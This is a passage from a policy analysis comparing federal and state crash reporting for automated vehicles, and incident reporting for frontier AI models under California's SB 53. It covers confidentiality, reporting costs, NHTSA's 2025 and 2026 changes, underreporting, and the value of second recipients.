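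The bill could also make more of each report secret. NHTSA's order limits confidentiality claims to three items, but the order would stop applying to automated driving systems once the repository's rules took effect. Part 512 sets no such limit, so unless NHTSA included one in the new rules, a company could try to claim confidentiality for the location of a crash or the injuries too. The agency already plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be a natural place to preserve the limit whatever Congress does.

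SB 53 leaves fewer questions open but gives the public much less information. A developer doesn't have to justify secrecy for any part of its report. Before passing a report on, Cal OES or the attorney general must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they may still share it (Counsel Stack). A copy sent to a federal agency would probably come under FOIA instead of California's law, so its secrecy would depend on the federal exemptions.

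Cal OES must also omit from its yearly summary anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Few companies train models large enough for the law to cover them. If only one reported a stolen model in a given year, even a short description could identify the company, and Cal OES might publish little more than the number of incidents.

Greater secrecy makes more sense for AI models than for cars. A report on how an intruder copied a model's weights could help the next intruder, while a description of a robotaxi hitting a pole carries no such risk. But SB 53 protects the date of an incident from disclosure as fully as the method of attack. Cal OES could be allowed to publish the date, the type of incident and whether anyone was hurt, and to withhold the technical account until the developer had fixed the weakness.

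### Whether secrecy makes companies more candid

The argument for secrecy is that a company will write a fuller account for agency engineers than for journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers. The best evidence comes from aviation. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system in which pilots and air traffic controllers describe their own mistakes, and the FAA generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. However, those reports are voluntary and come from individuals, whereas robotaxi companies are legally required to report crashes.

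Keeping reports confidential may help regulators get information even when reporting is mandatory. Under NHTSA's older early warning program, carmakers must send it information on warranty claims, consumer complaints and problems found in the field. In 2007 the agency's chief counsel determined that releasing several kinds of this data would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. Fear of publicity might lead companies to record less, and they can't report complaints they never recorded. The chief counsel's determination was a prediction, and NHTSA has not tested it on automated vehicles.

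The evidence on crash reports is thin, but most of it suggests that confidentiality does not make companies report more openly or promptly. Tesla redacted almost everything in its reports, yet in October 2025 NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). Tesla then asked the agency to keep parts of a submission in that audit confidential too, partly because the submission described how the company finds and investigates incidents. Waymo and Zoox have kept filing detailed public narratives. Cruise's private briefings and written reports both omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

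Some reports are missing for reasons unrelated to publicity. Consumer Reports (2026) cites two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later and of the other from federal investigators after a month, because it hadn't designed its data links to report crashes. A stricter duty to look for crashes would fix that, but more secrecy would not. Consumer Reports also wants a strong presumption that the details of a crash on a public road are public, with exceptions for genuine trade secrets.

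The companies' strongest evidence that publication reduces reporting is the 2023 dispute in California, where Waymo and Cruise gave less information to a commission that publishes its data. But the commission accepted totals in place of the details, and it later specified many of the fields that companies must report. NHTSA's order already specifies its fields and backs them with large fines. Publicity probably reduces reporting most where a company can choose what to include, so the free-text narrative is the part most likely to lose detail.

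NHTSA could test this with data it already has. It could take police records of serious crashes involving automated vehicles and check how many each company reported, how late, and how fully. If companies that redact their narratives omitted fewer important facts than companies that publish them, the case for secrecy would be much stronger. Tesla's robotaxi reports offer a smaller test. If their narratives become shorter or vaguer now that the public can read them, that would support the companies' argument, although Tesla chose to publish and might behave differently if a law forced it to.

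## Whether a single recipient is enough

Carmakers say reporting to several governments costs too much. Supporters of state reporting answer that a single recipient could lose interest, staff or legal authority, leaving nobody to notice a dangerous pattern. NHTSA's 2026 request to renew its crash reporting order is relevant to both claims because the agency had to estimate the cost and answer its critics.

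### What a report costs

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* assumes that each crash report takes an engineer one hour and an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager 20 minutes each, for a total of two hours. At an average labor cost of $126.29 an hour, each report costs about $253.

| Type of report | Reports a year | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, including updates | 4,037 | 8,084 | $1.02 million |
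| ADS, due in five days, including updates | 2,922 | 5,896 | $0.74 million |
| ADS, due monthly | 2,615 | 5,226 | $0.66 million |
| Total, from about 110 companies | 9,574 | 19,206 | $2.42 million |

The estimate is rough. The calculation assumes two hours of work per report, but the notice on the reporting form gives a figure of about 30 minutes. The Texas Department of Transportation (2026) thinks two hours may be too low for small companies, which have to coordinate engineers, lawyers and compliance staff for each report.

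The larger dispute is over the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's point that companies also have to screen crashes they never report. If carmakers spent an hour on each of the roughly 18,000 claims and notices they used to send NHTSA every year under its older program, the cost would rise by $2.3 million to $4.7 million. That is about 30 cents for each new vehicle sold in the United States. Screening could take longer, but it would have to take many times longer to matter to the price of a car.

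There seems to be no published estimate of the hours that state reporting takes. Staff slides prepared for Virginia's Autonomous Driving Workgroup (2026) compare what California, Pennsylvania and Nevada require but do not estimate the hours.

The cost of duplicate reports has an upper limit, though, because each crash happens in only one state. If all 50 states demanded a separate report on every ADS crash within their borders, companies would write at most one extra report for each federal one. Those 5,537 extra reports would cost about $1.4 million a year at NHTSA's rate. The Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses, so the duplicates would be worth their cost if they prevented one death every nine years.

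That ceiling leaves out the work of learning each state's rules, which grows with the number of states rather than the number of crashes. By NHTSA's count, an average ADS company spends 166 hours a year on federal reports. If it operated in eight states and needed 60 hours a year to keep up with each one's definitions and forms, it would spend another 480 hours a year, unless the states accepted copies of its federal reports.

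Governments also have to read the reports they collect. NHTSA expects to spend 15 minutes each on three-quarters of its reports and two hours each on the rest. That comes to 6,582 hours, the work of about three full-time analysts. A state with a tenth of the country's crashes could do the same first reading with a third of one person's time.

### What the June 2025 amendment removed

The federal program came close to ending. In late 2024 Reuters reported that one of President-elect Trump's transition teams had recommended eliminating it, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). The Department kept the program but narrowed it:

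| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Level 2 car towed away, with no other trigger | Report within five days | No report |
| Another vehicle hits an ADS vehicle, with $1,000 of damage or less and no other trigger | Monthly report | No report |
| New information about a reported crash | Update for anything material | Update for nine listed fields |
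| Month with no crashes | Company confirms that it had none | No report |
| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports it | One reports it, unless another has different information |

Some of these changes removed work of little value. NHTSA found that its staff often took several days to follow up on a report due within one day, while companies had to keep people on call through weekends. The agency also found that duplicate reports of the same crash gave investigators little information and sometimes confused them.

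Dropping the monthly confirmations may have been a bigger loss than it seems. A company that files nothing may have had no crashes, or it may have failed to report them. The old rule required it to tell the government which was true.

State officials objected to losing reports of minor crashes in which another vehicle hits an ADS vehicle. AAMVA (2026), the association of state motor vehicle administrators, argued that an automated car that fails to avoid another driver's mistake may have a fault in how it detects or responds to traffic. Its letter overstates the change in one place by treating the $1,000 threshold and who struck whom as a combined test, when a company must report a crash if either condition applies. But the association is right that a car that other drivers keep hitting lightly from behind no longer appears in the federal file.

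The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) cited a 2021 study that found other vehicles hit automated ones from behind at five times the national rate, and noted that NHTSA had investigated driver assistance systems for braking without cause. A rear-end collision that only scratches a bumper may be the first sign of such braking.

### What NHTSA kept in 2026

NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, four of them from one person. Most commenters supported keeping the order and wanted changes to it. One was IIHS (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that auto insurers fund. NHTSA turned down nearly every request:

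| Commenter | Main request | NHTSA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Automotive Innovation | End Level 2 reporting and bar state and local reporting duties | Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations; it agrees with replacing the state patchwork |
| Consumer Reports | Make companies look for crashes if their technology allows it | Keeps its definition of when a company has notice |
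| AAMVA | Collect minor crashes in which an ADS vehicle was struck | Minor collisions are less likely to be useful |
| Virginia Department of Transportation | Collect mileage, and give states unredacted reports | Mileage would change the program's focus; federal law bars sharing |
| Texas Department of Transportation | Give priority to events that block emergency crews, transit or traffic | New types of report would work against its streamlining |
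| IIHS | Collect monthly mileage by location, and keep one record per crash | Same answer on mileage; may improve how it presents the data |

The agency therefore resisted pressure from both directions. If it had been eager to stop collecting reports, it could have accepted the industry's proposal to drop Level 2, which would have cut filings by about 42 percent.

NHTSA was less careful with its legal authority. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting this information. The office gave NHTSA a three-year approval on March 6, 2023. On March 4, 2026, NHTSA asked for comment on renewing it, but by late May it was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed. An agency can't penalize anyone for refusing to answer without a valid approval. Companies appear to have kept reporting, but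 a company facing a fine for a crash it hid that spring would have had a defense.

The act doesn't apply to state agencies, so California's duty to report crashes would have continued through such a gap. A state can get this protection with little extra work by requiring reports only if federal reporting stops.

### NHTSA's interest and staff

NHTSA's mandate gives it reasons both to watch automated vehicles closely and to regulate them lightly. Under the framework it announced in April 2025, NHTSA is supposed to put the safety of current operations first, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and help companies deploy their vehicles commercially. It issued the narrower reporting order on the same day.

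Its actions since then, including the July 2026 letter to developers about emergency scenes and the November inquiry into Waymo and school buses, don't suggest that it has lost interest.

Staffing is a more serious worry. NHTSA lost employees in the federal workforce cuts of 2025, including some who worked on automated vehicles, and its renewal request doesn't include the number of people who now read the reports. Virginia's transportation department told the agency that the value of the data depends on having enough staff to analyze, investigate and enforce. Only about three people are needed for the first reading, so the shortage would affect investigations, which need engineers and can last for years. A state can't replace that work, but it can restrict vehicles on its own roads while the federal investigation continues.

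### Crashes that nobody reported

Consumer Reports says that many companies have drastically underreported crashes, though its 2025 statement gives no count. Known cases include the two Ford crashes that the company learned of weeks late and the Tesla reports that arrived months late. NHTSA says it reads police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to make sure companies report what they should. It doesn't say in its renewal request how often it finds something missing.

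Comparing the federal reports with California's might seem the obvious way to find out, but no published study appears to have matched the two sets crash by crash and listed the events found in only one. Several studies have used both for other purposes:

- *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation*, from 2023, combined California's collision reports with federal ones by matching the fields they shared, after software and a language model had extracted the facts from California's PDF forms. The aim was a bigger sample for studying injuries.
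- *AVOID* (2023), the public dataset that came out of the same effort, adds news stories and social media posts.
- *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) counted Cruise's driverless crashes in San Francisco in the federal file, then subtracted those recorded by the California Public Utilities Commission under one of the company's permits. The remainder were crashes under a second permit, which did not require Cruise to report them to the commission. The subtraction assumes that the federal file is complete, so it can't reveal a crash missing from it.

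The press is a poor substitute for mandatory reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared California's collision reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news about harm involving AI, from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded between zero and four automated-vehicle incidents a month, while the state recorded between zero and 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, so one explains less than 2 percent of the variation in the other. Journalists can still catch individual cases. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* on an investigation that had identified three more deaths behind redacted federal records.

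Too many records can also be a problem. In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), IIHS excluded a quarter of the unique federal records it examined because there was no crash, the incident was not on a public road or the car was under manual control. It judged 78 percent of the rest less severe than the crashes people usually report to police. That left about 17 of every 100 records for a fair comparison with human drivers.

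### How to estimate what is missing

Police crash records would be a better check than a second report from the company. Suppose companies sent NHTSA reports of 200 serious crashes in a state, police recorded 100, and 80 appear on both lists. NHTSA has reports of 80 percent of the crashes that police recorded. If it has the same share of the crashes that police did not record, the true total is about 200 ÷ 0.8 = 250, and about 50 crashes are missing from NHTSA's records.

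Ecologists use this method to count animals they can't see all at once. It works only if being on one list doesn't make a crash more likely to be on the other. Bad crashes attract attention from both the police and the company, so the real number missing would probably be higher than 50.

Checking federal crash reports against police records requires exact dates and places, which NHTSA removes or companies redact. Virginia's transportation department says it therefore cannot make this check or find crashes that companies left out. It also complains that companies often fill in several fields with "see narrative" and then redact the narrative, which removes several answers at once. California's DMV now gets the full reports, so it could do the first proper comparison.

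### When a second report adds information

A state can benefit from receiving an exact copy of a federal report, because state and federal reviewers may make different mistakes. Suppose NHTSA overlooks 10 percent of the serious defects described in its reports, and a state agency with fewer engineers overlooks half. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 5 percent. But if a company leaves the crucial fact out of a report, as Cruise did, sending copies to more agencies will not reveal it.

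A second report is therefore most useful if the recipient asks a new question, can act on the answer without waiting for NHTSA, or can compare it with evidence of its own:

| What a second government receives | New facts | Power to act alone | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV's copy of a federal crash report | None beyond the federal report | Yes, over permits | Only if compared with police records |
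| California's mileage and hard-braking reports | Yes | Yes, over permits | Partly |
| Stoppage records, if San Francisco could read them | Yes | Little | Yes, against dispatch logs |
| A copy of a federal crash report sent to Austin | None beyond the federal report | Little, under Texas law | Only if compared with city records |

By this standard, a city that neither regulates the cars nor keeps its own records would gain little from a copy except the ability to plan. Mileage by location would be much more useful, because NHTSA has declined to collect it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities. The city figures in Virginia's slides vary widely. In Phoenix, Waymo had 1.1 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.63 for people. In Austin it had 3.6,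 compared with 3.48, but over only 600,000 miles, or about two crashes. A local official needs the mileage to judge whether a worrying rate is based on enough driving to be meaningful.

Pennsylvania asks for earlier notice and different facts. It wants a first report within six hours of a serious crash, a follow-up within 24, and mileage by road type and zip code twice a year. A draft rule there would add counts of encounters with work zones and school zones, and delays in remote operation.

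Virginia shows how a federal refusal can produce the patchwork that the industry fears. In April its transportation department told NHTSA that strong federal reporting was the most efficient arrangement, and warned that more states might create their own programs if the federal requirements shrank. NHTSA declined in May to add mileage or share unredacted reports. In August the workgroup's staff recommended that Virginia require an unredacted copy of each federal report, collect nearly the same data as California, and add Pennsylvania's breakdown by road type and zip code. That month the libertarian Reason Foundation (2026) gave Texas senators similar advice in *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program*, so the demand for state data doesn't come only from people who want more regulation.

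A second recipient is even easier to justify for AI models, because there are far fewer incidents. Suppose each of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI took 100 hours to describe. Writing them all up a second time would cost about $1 million at NHTSA's labor rates, or a few times that at an AI company's salaries, and sending a copy of the original reports would cost almost nothing. The federal recipient proposed in the FRONTIER Act would also be new, so there is no record to show whether it would take reports seriously.

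### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The industry could strengthen its case by publishing the hours companies spend on California's reports, with time spent copying a federal report listed separately from time spent answering new questions. Legislators could then see whether the burden comes from having two recipients or two sets of definitions. If most of the time goes to different definitions, that would support common forms, which let states keep their copies.

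States should have to show what they did with the data. California could publish how often a company's report led the DMV to demand footage, restrict a fleet or tell NHTSA something it didn't know. If several years passed without such a case, it would be hard to justify the state collecting its own copies of crash reports, except as insurance against a federal lapse.

Matching police records with unredacted company reports would show what share of the serious crashes recorded by police are also reported to NHTSA. A single recipient looks much safer if that share is 98 percent than if it is 70 percent. NHTSA could receive every report and still not act, so the test should also measure how long it took to open an investigation after the third similar report.
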